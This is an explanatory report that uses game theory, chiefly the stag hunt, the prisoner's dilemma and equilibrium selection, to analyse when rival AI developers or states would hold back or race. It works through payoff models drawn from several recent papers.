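# Assurance games over AI restraint: equilibrium selection and strategic uncertainty

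## The assurance game and the terms used here

An assurance game, or stag hunt, is a situation in which each party does best by doing what the others do, and all of them would rather everyone cooperate than no one. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on other people's choices. Some writers on AI use it to explain why two developers both race even though they understand the danger of going too fast, prefer that both slow down, and would each stop if sure the other had stopped.

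People in the industry described something close to this several times in 2026. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, from the news outlet Transformer, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said at Davos in January that they would like a slower pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Over nine hours in September, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in December.

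Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could, in theory, slow down on its own at any time. But the companies' proposals depended on the others acting too and, to some extent, on government regulation.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number, and a higher payoff means only that the player prefers that outcome. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish interests.

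Here the players are two AI developers, or two states. Each can either restrain, which means holding back the development of AI capabilities, or race, which means developing them at full speed. Both choose "simultaneously". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, this term describes what the players know about each other's choices rather than when they choose. Two developers whose decisions fall months apart still play this game if neither can see what the other has decided.

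Two players with two actions each make four outcomes, so each player has four payoffs:

- R, when both restrain
- S, when it restrains and the other races (a player in this position is a lone restrainer)
- T, when it races and the other restrains
- P, when both race.

The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. These names come from work on the prisoner's dilemma, which they fit better than the assurance game.

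A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular action by the other side. An equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. Neither player can gain by changing its action alone, but the equilibrium can still be bad for both players.

The first table below shows an assurance game with the usual stag hunt payoffs, which appear in both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) and the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

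**Assurance game (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 3)**

| | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The other table changes one payoff. Racing alone now brings 5 instead of 3.

**Prisoner's dilemma (R = 4, S = 0, T = 5, P = 3)**

| | Other restrains | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other side restrains, a player gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If the other side races, the player gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is the best response either way, so a player can choose without predicting what the other side will do. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and each side gets 3, although each would get 4 if both restrained.

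In the assurance game the best response to racing is still to race, since 3 beats 0. But the best response to restraint is now to restrain, since 4 beats 3. That gives two equilibria. If both restrain, neither wants to leave. If both race, neither wants to leave that either, because whoever stops first drops from 3 to 0. (There is a third equilibrium on paper, in which each side picks at random and restrains with a probability of exactly 3/4. It is a knife edge: the slightest shift in what either side expects tips both of them into one of the other two.)

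In an assurance game, R is greater than both T and P, and P is greater than S. T and P are equal in the table, but they don't have to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R. A developer that knew for certain its rival was restraining would therefore restrain in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

We can't answer that question from public calls for a slowdown, because a developer who says it would like everybody to slow down ranks R above P, and players in both games do that. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this, and Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race between states to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the assurance game. Which table fits depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the prize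 for winning.

People can easily overlook the comparison between R and T. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces part of a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia built one alone, or if both built. If both built (P), Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. If only Russia built (S), Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson favoured building because P was better than S. As Jervis points out, the memo left out the case in which neither side builds (R), so Nicholson did not compare R with T.

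### The stag hunt

The name "stag hunt" comes from a short passage in Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. A group of people set out to catch a deer, and each has to stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. When a hare comes within reach of one of them, he goes after it, and his companions lose the deer.

Rousseau gave no payoffs. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, lists what the story leaves open, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the stag, and then assigns numbers. Hunting the stag together is worth 4, hunting it alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever anyone else does. The first table uses these payoffs, with restraint replacing the stag and racing replacing the hare.

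The modern version also changes the hunter's motive. Rousseau describes people who "hardly thought of the morrow", and his hunter leaves his post because he lacks foresight, not because he doubts the others will stay. In the game theorists' version, the hunter plans ahead and would rather have venison, but he goes for the hare because he suspects that someone else is about to.

The other name comes from economics. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, set out two games with many players while asking how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains the "isolation paradox" as a prisoner's dilemma for many people, and the "assurance problem" as a game in which cooperating is each person's best choice if everyone else cooperates, but not otherwise. Each person wants assurance that the others will cooperate, and without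 enough confidence that they will, each person's best choice is to defect.

### The critical belief

How much confidence is enough? Suppose a player thinks the other side will restrain with probability q. On average restraint then pays qR + (1 − q)S, and racing pays qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), which means when q is at least

**q\* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))**

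This is the critical belief, the probability of the rival restraining above which restraint is the better choice. At exactly q\*, restraining and racing have the same expected payoff. P − S is what a player loses by restraining when its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by restraining when its rival restrains. In the assurance table these are 3 and 1, so q\* = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

A developer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to restrain expects a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it restrains. At 70%, the expected payoff from restraint falls to 2.8, so it races. If both developers hold the 70% belief, each thinks the other will probably restrain and would like to join it, but both race and get 3 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. Afterwards, each sees that its rival raced, as a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would have done, so the experience is unlikely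 to make either more trusting.

Skyrms makes a similar point about a cautious hunter who has no idea what the other will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely. With these payoffs, that hunter chooses hare, which game theorists call the "risk dominant" choice. Skyrms concludes that rational players can still reach the better outcome, but need "a measure of trust" to do so.

For the prisoner's dilemma table, the formula gives 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice there.

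The order of the four payoffs determines which game is being played, but q\* also depends on their relative sizes, and S can matter a great deal. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Changing S to −16 in the assurance table, with the other payoffs unchanged, raises q\* from 75% to 95%, while changing it to 2 lowers q\* to 50%. In all three versions, the players rank the outcomes in the same order and would both choose mutual restraint if they could choose together.

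Jervis also lists what makes cooperation between states more likely, and his list maps onto the formula. Larger gains from mutual cooperation raise R, smaller losses from cooperating alone raise S, smaller gains from exploiting the other side lower T, and larger losses from mutual conflict lower P. Each of these changes lowers q\*. The last item, anything that makes each side expect more cooperation from the other, raises q and leaves q\* unchanged.

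### Three reasons why restraint fails

A race between two developers can have at least three causes. They call for different remedies, but the race looks the same to an outsider in each case.

One is that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where Jervis finds both offensive and defensive reasons to defect. A player races partly to protect itself and partly to take advantage of a rival who has stopped. Reassurance doesn't help here and may make things worse, since a developer who is certain of its rival's restraint can race and collect T. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty for racing. The prisoner's dilemma may be part of the real situation, since Huamani and Chan name profit among the obstacles to a slowdown. In September 2026 they described Anthropic and OpenAI as heading towards possibly record-breaking stock market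 listings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

A player may also misjudge the danger. Even if the true payoffs are those of an assurance game, a developer that greatly underestimates the chance of catastrophe will overrate the value of racing alone and act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Rousseau's hunter, who lacks foresight, makes a similar mistake. Better evidence about the risk could change the developer's mind.

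Or the players may agree about the danger and rank the outcomes in the same way, but be unsure what to expect of one another. Each would restrain if it were confident enough that the other would. Uncertainty about what the other players will do is called strategic uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from uncertainty about the structure of the game, which includes who is playing and what the payoffs are. The rest of this report is about strategic uncertainty, the third cause.

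Strategic uncertainty can persist in an assurance game even when everyone knows the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows the other's payoffs, and knows that the other is rational, can work out that the other will race. The same reasoning can't predict a rival's choice in an assurance game, because a rational rival will do whatever it expects the developer to do, whether that is racing or restraint. The developer therefore has to know what the rival predicts, and the rival has the same problem in predicting the developer.

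In practice the three causes overlap. Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter in a stag hunt might fear that another will give up his own first choice. The other hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may be worried about a third member of the group. So a developer who judges the danger correctly may still race because it suspects that its rival misjudges it. For states, Jervis adds the fear that a government content today may not be content later, since leaders cannot bind their successors. Talking about these worries does not necessarily help, because a hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to expect him to leave, and so to leave first.

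## When an AI race is an assurance game and when it is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether an AI race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether R, the payoff when both sides show restraint, is greater than T, the payoff from racing alone. Philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen's August 2026 post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, contains a small model for working this out.

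### The worked model

Two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. If neither builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. If one or both try, whoever gets there first either keeps control of the system or loses it. With probability d the winner loses control, and the catastrophe costs both sides C. Otherwise the winner gains W and the other side loses l. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. This gives the four payoffs:

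- R = 0
- T = (1 − d)W − dC
- S = −(1 − d)l − dC
- P = (1 − d)(W − l)/2 − dC

The term dC appears in S as well as in T and P because a player who restrains alone still suffers a catastrophe that its rival causes. The model also assumes that only the first system matters, since it could defeat or prevent any later one.

If the other side races, racing is always the better reply. P − S comes to (1 − d)(W + l)/2, which is above zero unless catastrophe is certain. So the type of game depends on what a developer would do against a rival that restrains. It prefers to restrain when T is below 0, that is, when dC > (1 − d)W. Adding dW to both sides and dividing by W + C gives

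**d > W / (W + C)**

The race is an assurance game above this crossover and normally a prisoner's dilemma below it, where T is greater than R. The crossover is at 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad (C = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The next table sets W = 10, l = 10 and C = 90.

| d | R | T | P | S | Game | Critical belief q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
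| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Crossover | 100% |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | Assurance game | 63% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game | 44% |

At 5% danger, both developers prefer the 0 they get if neither races to the −4.5 they get if both do, but each would get 5 by racing alone. At 20% danger, a developer would get −10 by racing alone, so each wants to race only if it expects the other to.

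### Why the loss from losing drops out

The crossover does not depend on the loss l, because l is in neither R nor T. R is the payoff when no one races, so there is no race to lose, and T is the payoff from racing alone, when a developer can't be beaten.

The usual argument that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about how terrible it would be to lose. Papenhausen quotes Hunter Ash's version, that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival could build the system in secret, keep control of it and win. That outcome is S. A low S gives a developer good reason to race against a rival that is racing, which is true in both games, but no reason to race against one that is restraining. In this model the crossover reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

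One reader who commented on the essay thought this was possible, because the winner might control the resources of the universe, and a leader might think superintelligence would let them live more or less forever instead of ageing. A large enough W makes the race a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of danger.

The loss l still affects how much trust a player needs to choose restraint. At 20% danger, raising l from 10 to 90 leaves T at −10 but lowers P to −50 and S to −90. The critical belief rises from 44% to 80%. So a larger loss cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to reach.

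An exception arises when losing is less bad than winning is good. With l = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint as long as d is below about 5.3%. Game theorists call this deadlock, and neither side would gain from an agreement to restrain both.

### Whose danger counts

The model uses the same d whether one side races or both do. That is a strong assumption, because a developer with no rival close behind could take more care. The crossover depends on the danger when only one side races. Suppose d is 8% when one side races and 15% when both do. T is then 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger when both sides end up racing is well above 10%.

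A larger gap can have the opposite effect. If the danger is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, P falls to −27 while S stays at −26. Restraint is then better even against a rival that races, so no assurance is needed, and the game is called a harmony game. Papenhausen noted in a reply to a reader that this can arise if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

### The RAND models

A model published by the research organisation RAND has a title that seems to contradict Papenhausen's. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country receives a payoff of A and the other receives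 B. If both go at the same pace, they have equal chances of winning, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it brings on the cost c. Accelerating against an accelerating rival raises the chance from x to 0.5, which is worth the same amount, and c has to be paid anyway. Acceleration is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when

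**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

For example, when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 24. Above 24, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, another name for the assurance game. Despite the title, the model can produce either game, depending on how the risk compares with the advantage of being first.

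The models differ, however, in how a worse outcome for the loser affects the game. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, a worse result for the country that comes second (a lower B) widens A − B and can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The corresponding change in Papenhausen's model, a larger l, never does this. The difference arises because restraint in Papenhausen's model means that nobody builds if both sides restrain. In the RAND model, somebody still builds AGI, only more carefully, so one side loses even when both restrain, and each is tempted to race to avoid losing. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all looks more like Papenhausen's model, and an agreement to develop it at a safer pace looks more like RAND's.

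Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Mutual restraint can then be an equilibrium even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. This requires the returns when both countries go at the baseline pace to exceed the returns from accelerating alone by a large enough margin. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any one round, the smaller that margin needs to be.

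Repeated play has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation. In both RAND papers, as in Papenhausen, a large enough shared danger can change the game.

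### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, doesn't remove the incentive to race. Tan's game ends when one of two players deploys AGI. The winner takes everything, and both suffer if the system goes wrong. In the symbols of the worked model, with I for the cost of the investment, the leader's payoff is (1 − d)W − dC − I and the follower's is −dC. The difference is (1 − d)W − I. The catastrophe term, dC, cancels out, so leading beats following whenever W is greater than I/(1 − d).

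Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if W is greater than (I + dC)/(1 − d). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this region, each player would rather deploy than follow, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. With d at 20%, C at 90 and I at 2, the region runs from 2.5 to 25. If the prize is 10, which is inside the region, the leader expects −12 and the follower −18. A larger C makes the region wider.

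The cancellation is correct, and it also happens in Papenhausen's model, where C drops out of P − S. But it comes from comparing leading with following, and somebody deploys in both cases, so the comparison leaves out the option that nobody deploys. Nicholson's railway memo had the same gap.

Tan defends the omission on the grounds that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas this model is about a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. That amounts to setting q, the probability that the rival restrains, to zero. A player with that belief also races in an assurance game. The suicide region describes what mutual racing is like for players already stuck in it. It is compatible with either game, so it doesn't show that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

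Tan compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state considering a nuclear first strike can wait and keep the peace, which is worth about 0, so the size of the catastrophe does deter it. If I is zero, Tan's formula for the nuclear case gives exactly the crossover in the worked model, d = W/(W + C). The AI case differs because Tan assumes that a rival will win the prize if a developer waits, because the developer has no equivalent of a retaliatory strike to deter it. But in an assurance game, a rival that expects restraint has its own reason to hold back.

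The same assumption underlies Tan's view that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That would be a serious objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game an agreement can succeed by changing what each side expects. Tan allows for something like this if reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, since the leader could then ignore the threat and weigh the catastrophe after all.

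Who bears the catastrophe also matters, though not for the comparison between R and T. If it hurt only the developer that lost control, then at 20% danger in the worked model T would still be −10, but P would be −9 and S would be −8, so restraint would be best whatever the rival did. A lone restrainer gets so little from its caution because the harm is shared. One of Tan's remedies is therefore a liability that only the player who deploys has to pay, which does not cancel out.

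A developer that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to race. Leading gives it an added benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to C times the difference in danger. With C at 90 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 9. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most worried about disaster can have the strongest reason to lead.

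### Models in which mutual restraint is stable

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from much the same premises as Tan and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these premises also make racing dangerous. A rival that expects to be defeated has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to overpower other countries' armies is also a threat to its makers if they lose control of it. Even if they keep control, the few people in charge would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

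All three dangers apply to a state that races alone, so they lower T. Tan concludes that no state can safely wait in a winner-takes-all contest, while Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning such a contest is worth much less than it seems. They also think a state can come to expect its rival to show restraint, whereas Tan assumes the rival will race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a trust dilemma with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The critical probability is 1/9, so a state would restrain even if it thought its rival was only 12% likely to do the same. They say that this probability falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, and conclude that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

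This is true if the gap widens because R goes up, but not in general. In the worked model, raising l from 10 to 90 widened the gap between R and P from 18 to 50 but raised the critical belief from 44% to 80%. Setting l equal to C is also close to Katzke and Futerman's assumption that, for states, being at an enemy's mercy is as bad as extinction.

Another example from the paper shows how confident a state may need to be in its rival's restraint before it holds back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers an equal disaster whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This doesn't undermine the case that the game is an assurance game,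 but the claim that weak verification would be enough depends heavily on how states regard defeat.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but pausing is slower. If both pause, one of them still wins eventually, and safely. They find four "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe is and how far ahead the leading state is. When the two are level, the outcome of a race is fairly predictable and the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results:

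- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

With the same 15% danger, the worked model becomes an assurance game only when a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is much lower in Roussel and colleagues' model because a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely, and so gives up less. If it wins while its rival is racing, it also prevents the catastrophe, which is why their model has a range in which pausing alone is best. In the worked model, a state that pauses alone can neither win nor prevent the catastrophe. As in RAND's model, a stable pause is easier here when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser.

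In their fourth world, one state is far enough ahead that it may prefer to pause whatever its rival does, while the state behind it sees a chance to catch up and races. This is not an assurance game. More trust would not help, because the trailing state would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing (R = 3, T = 4, P = 2, S = 0). They argue that a race would bring several kinds of catastrophic risk, so they lower P, the payoff when both sides race, to 1. After this change, racing is still the better choice against a restrainer. They then question whether the winner would dominate everyone else, since rivals might steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not be enough. They therefore lower T to 3, equal to R,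 and conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

With those numbers, the race is still very nearly a prisoner's dilemma. Racing and restraint are equally good against a restrainer, and racing is better against a racer, so the critical belief is 100%, meaning that restraint is as good as racing only if the other side is certain to restrain. The two authors warn against reading much into the exact figures. They expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would put R above T and make the game an assurance game. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. Their argument needs at least one of these additions. Grace (2026) goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* and questions whether going fast is even in the racer's own interest.

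Katzke and Futerman accept that the winner would dominate, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, but both pairs conclude that T is lower than supporters of racing think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with Tan about what to expect of the rival. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They say that no opponent is certain to do so, and that a state that starts racing makes the other more likely to follow.

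## Risk dominance against payoff dominance

An assurance game over AI restraint has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour either. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, in which they tried to work out from the payoffs alone which equilibrium rational players would choose. They used two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, which select different equilibria in many assurance games.

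### The two criteria

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Mutual restraint is payoff dominant in every assurance game because R is, by definition, greater than P for both developers.

Risk dominance depends on what each player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A developer that races when its rival restrains loses R − T. A developer that restrains when its rival races loses P − S. As van Damme (2002) explains in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, Harsanyi and Selten multiplied the two players' losses at each equilibrium and compared the products. Mutual restraint is risk dominant when

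**(R₁ − T₁)(R₂ − T₂) > (P₁ − S₁)(P₂ − S₂)**

where the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two developers. If they have the same payoffs, this reduces to R − T > P − S, which is the same as saying that the critical belief q\* is below one half. It is also the same as R + S > T + P, so restraint is the better choice for a developer that gives its rival an even chance of restraining.

In the stag hunt table, restraint is payoff dominant but racing is risk dominant. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the two losses are 8 and 1, so restraint is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

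Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule for games of this size from four conditions. Every comparison must end in a win for one equilibrium or a tie. The result must be a tie if the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different equilibrium. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with nothing else changed, must never count against it. If players have the same best response to every belief in two games, the result must be the same in both.

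### How dangerous a race has to be

In the worked model, P − S is (1 − d)(W + l)/2 and R − T is dC − (1 − d)W. Restraint is therefore risk dominant when dC is greater than (1 − d)k, where k = (3W + l)/2, or

**d > k / (k + C)**

This is the formula for the crossover, W/(W + C), with k in place of W. Since k is at least one and a half times W, the danger must always be greater for restraint to be risk dominant than for it to be an equilibrium.

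With W = 10 and C = 90, the crossover is at 10%. If losing is as bad as winning is good (l = 10), k is 20 and restraint becomes risk dominant at about 18%. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe (l = 90), k is 60 and the threshold is 40%. Only the ratios matter, so W = 1, C = 9 and l = 1 or 9 give the same percentages.

| d | q\* if l = 10 | Risk dominant | q\* if l = 90 | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
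| 15% | 63% | Racing | 89% | Racing |
| 20% | 44% | Restraint | 80% | Racing |
| 30% | 26% | Restraint | 64% | Racing |
| 40% | 17% | Restraint | 50% | Tie |
| 50% | 11% | Restraint | 38% | Restraint |

As before, mutual restraint remains stable if a side that restrains alone loses more, but each side must be more confident that the other will restrain. At 15% danger, the confidence required rises from 63% to 89%.

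*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes an agreement above the crossover as feasible in game-theoretic terms, because a treaty doesn't strictly need enforcement once both sides are sure of each other. Papenhausen adds that verification and assurance are the hard part. The essay mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. With these payoffs, a developer who puts the danger between 10% and 18% can keep to an agreement it trusts, but would race if it had no evidence about its rival.

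A worse catastrophe lowers the threshold, but only up to a point if the loss from defeat rises with it. Suppose a state considers defeat as bad as extinction, so that l = C. The threshold is then (3W + C)/(3W + 3C), which stays above one third however large C becomes. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover falls to 1%, but restraint is risk dominant for this state only above 34%.

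When two developers differ in how much they fear losing, one's fear can give the other a reason to race. Suppose the danger is 20%, and one developer has l = 10 and the other l = 90. Each loses 10 if it alone breaks mutual restraint, so the product of their losses is 100. If both are racing, the first loses 8 by stopping alone and the second loses 40, for a product of 320. The larger product makes racing risk dominant. If both developers had l = 10, restraint would be risk dominant at the same danger. With the mixed pair, the danger has to reach about 26% before restraint becomes risk dominant.

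### Which criterion should come first?

Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance when the two criteria disagreed. They assumed that rational players can rely on one another's "collective rationality". On this view, both developers should choose restraint if each can see that mutual restraint is better for both and knows that the other can see it.

Van Damme does not find Harsanyi and Selten's arguments convincing, and notes that they conceded in a postscript that the arguments were not compelling. They had been considering an objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In the stag hunt that Aumann discussed, each player wants the other to hunt stag even if he does not plan to do so himself, so his promise to hunt stag gives the other no information about his plans. The worked model has the same feature, since T is greater than P and even a developer that intends to race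 would like its rival to restrain. Harsanyi and Selten concluded that players could not count on talking to reach the better equilibrium, so payoff dominance had to be part of what they meant by rationality from the start.

Whether payoff dominance should be part of rationality depends on whether players reason as individuals or as a group. Subtracting 2 from a player's payoff in the stag hunt table whenever the other player restrains lowers R from 4 to 2 and T from 3 to 1, and leaves P at 3 and S at 0. Neither player's own choice affects whether it loses the 2, so each faces the same decision as before, and q\* is still 75%. But mutual racing, at 3 each, is now better for both than mutual restraint, at 2 each, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium has changed even though neither player's incentives have.

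This reason for changing the prediction will seem strange to someone who thinks each player should ask only "what is best for me, given what I expect?", but sensible to someone who thinks players can ask "what is best for us?" Harsanyi and Selten's fourth condition for risk dominance rules out changing the prediction for this reason, while payoff dominance allows it.

Harsanyi later changed his mind about how to select an equilibrium. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, then using these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium and selecting the one with the highest probability. Van Damme notes that Harsanyi also proposed to stop comparing equilibria by their payoffs, and to compare the riskiness of all of them at once instead of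 in pairs.

Van Damme is wary of discarding equilibria just because they are worse for everyone. If players can communicate or make binding agreements, he prefers to include these options as moves in the game and then look for its equilibria. For AI developers, that means modelling a treaty or a conditional promise explicitly, rather than assuming that they will reach mutual restraint because it has the higher payoff.

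Van Damme ends with a difficulty for any theory that selects one equilibrium. If some players are committed to their part of a solution, it seems reasonable to require that the rest still be a solution for the other players. Norde and colleagues proved in 1996 that a theory must accept every equilibrium if it meets this requirement, always gives an answer, and has a player acting alone maximise its payoff. A theory that picks between mutual restraint and mutual racing must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

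### What an even-chance belief assumes

Harsanyi and Selten's reasoning behind the even-chance test was less direct than assuming that each developer thinks its rival will toss a coin. Each developer supposes that its rival already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns probability z to the possibility that this equilibrium is mutual restraint. It then restrains if z is greater than q\*. The other developer doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it expects restraint with probability 1 − q\*.

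At 15% danger with l = 10, each developer therefore expects its rival to restrain with probability 37%. It would restrain only if that probability were above the critical belief of 63%, so it races. At 20% danger, the probability rises to 56% and the critical belief falls to 44%, so it restrains. In a symmetric two-action game, this method always gives the same answer as the even-chance test, because 1 − q\* is greater than q\* exactly when q\* is below one half.

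Drawing both developers' beliefs at random in this way also shows how strongly a game can favour racing. At 15% danger with l = 10, both would restrain 14% of the time and both would race 40% of the time. In the remaining cases, one would restrain while the other raced. With l = 90, both would restrain about 1% of the time and both would race 80% of the time.

Treating all beliefs as equally likely makes sense only for players who know nothing useful about each other. Harsanyi and Selten chose to model such players so that their solution would depend on the game's mathematical structure, not its history or setting, and the same payoffs would always give the same answer.

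AI developers have some evidence about each other, such as whether a rival has kept earlier commitments, how fast it is buying computing power and what its staff say. A developer that is 80% confident in its rival should restrain at 15% danger with l = 10, even though racing is risk dominant. One that is only 30% confident should race at 20% danger, even though restraint is risk dominant. Risk dominance is a default for players without evidence, and players with evidence should compare q with q\* instead.

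### p-dominance

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced a measure that extends the even-chance test to any probability p. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player believes the others will play their part with probability at least p. The lower p is, the less confident players have to be in each other to play their part.

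In the symmetric game, mutual restraint is p-dominant for any p of at least q\*, and mutual racing for any p of at least 1 − q\*. At 15% danger with l = 90, the lowest such p is 89% for restraint and 11% for racing, so a developer who is 88% sure that its rival will restrain would still race. Risk dominance is the special case where an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below one half.

The p-dominance measure also works for games with more than two actions, such as a choice between restraining, racing and restraining while preparing to race. An action can be the best response when the rival is equally likely to choose either of two actions, but a bad response once a third is possible. A low p rules this out, because the action remains best as long as the rival plays the matching action with probability at least p, however the remaining probability is divided among the other actions.

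Shin and colleagues used p-dominance to explain why a lack of common knowledge can leave only one equilibrium. They combined it with the "belief potential" of an information system, which describes what the players know and what they believe about one another's beliefs. If the p an equilibrium needs is below the belief potential, that equilibrium is the only one selected. An equilibrium that needs little trust can then be selected over one that needs more, even if all the players would prefer the second.

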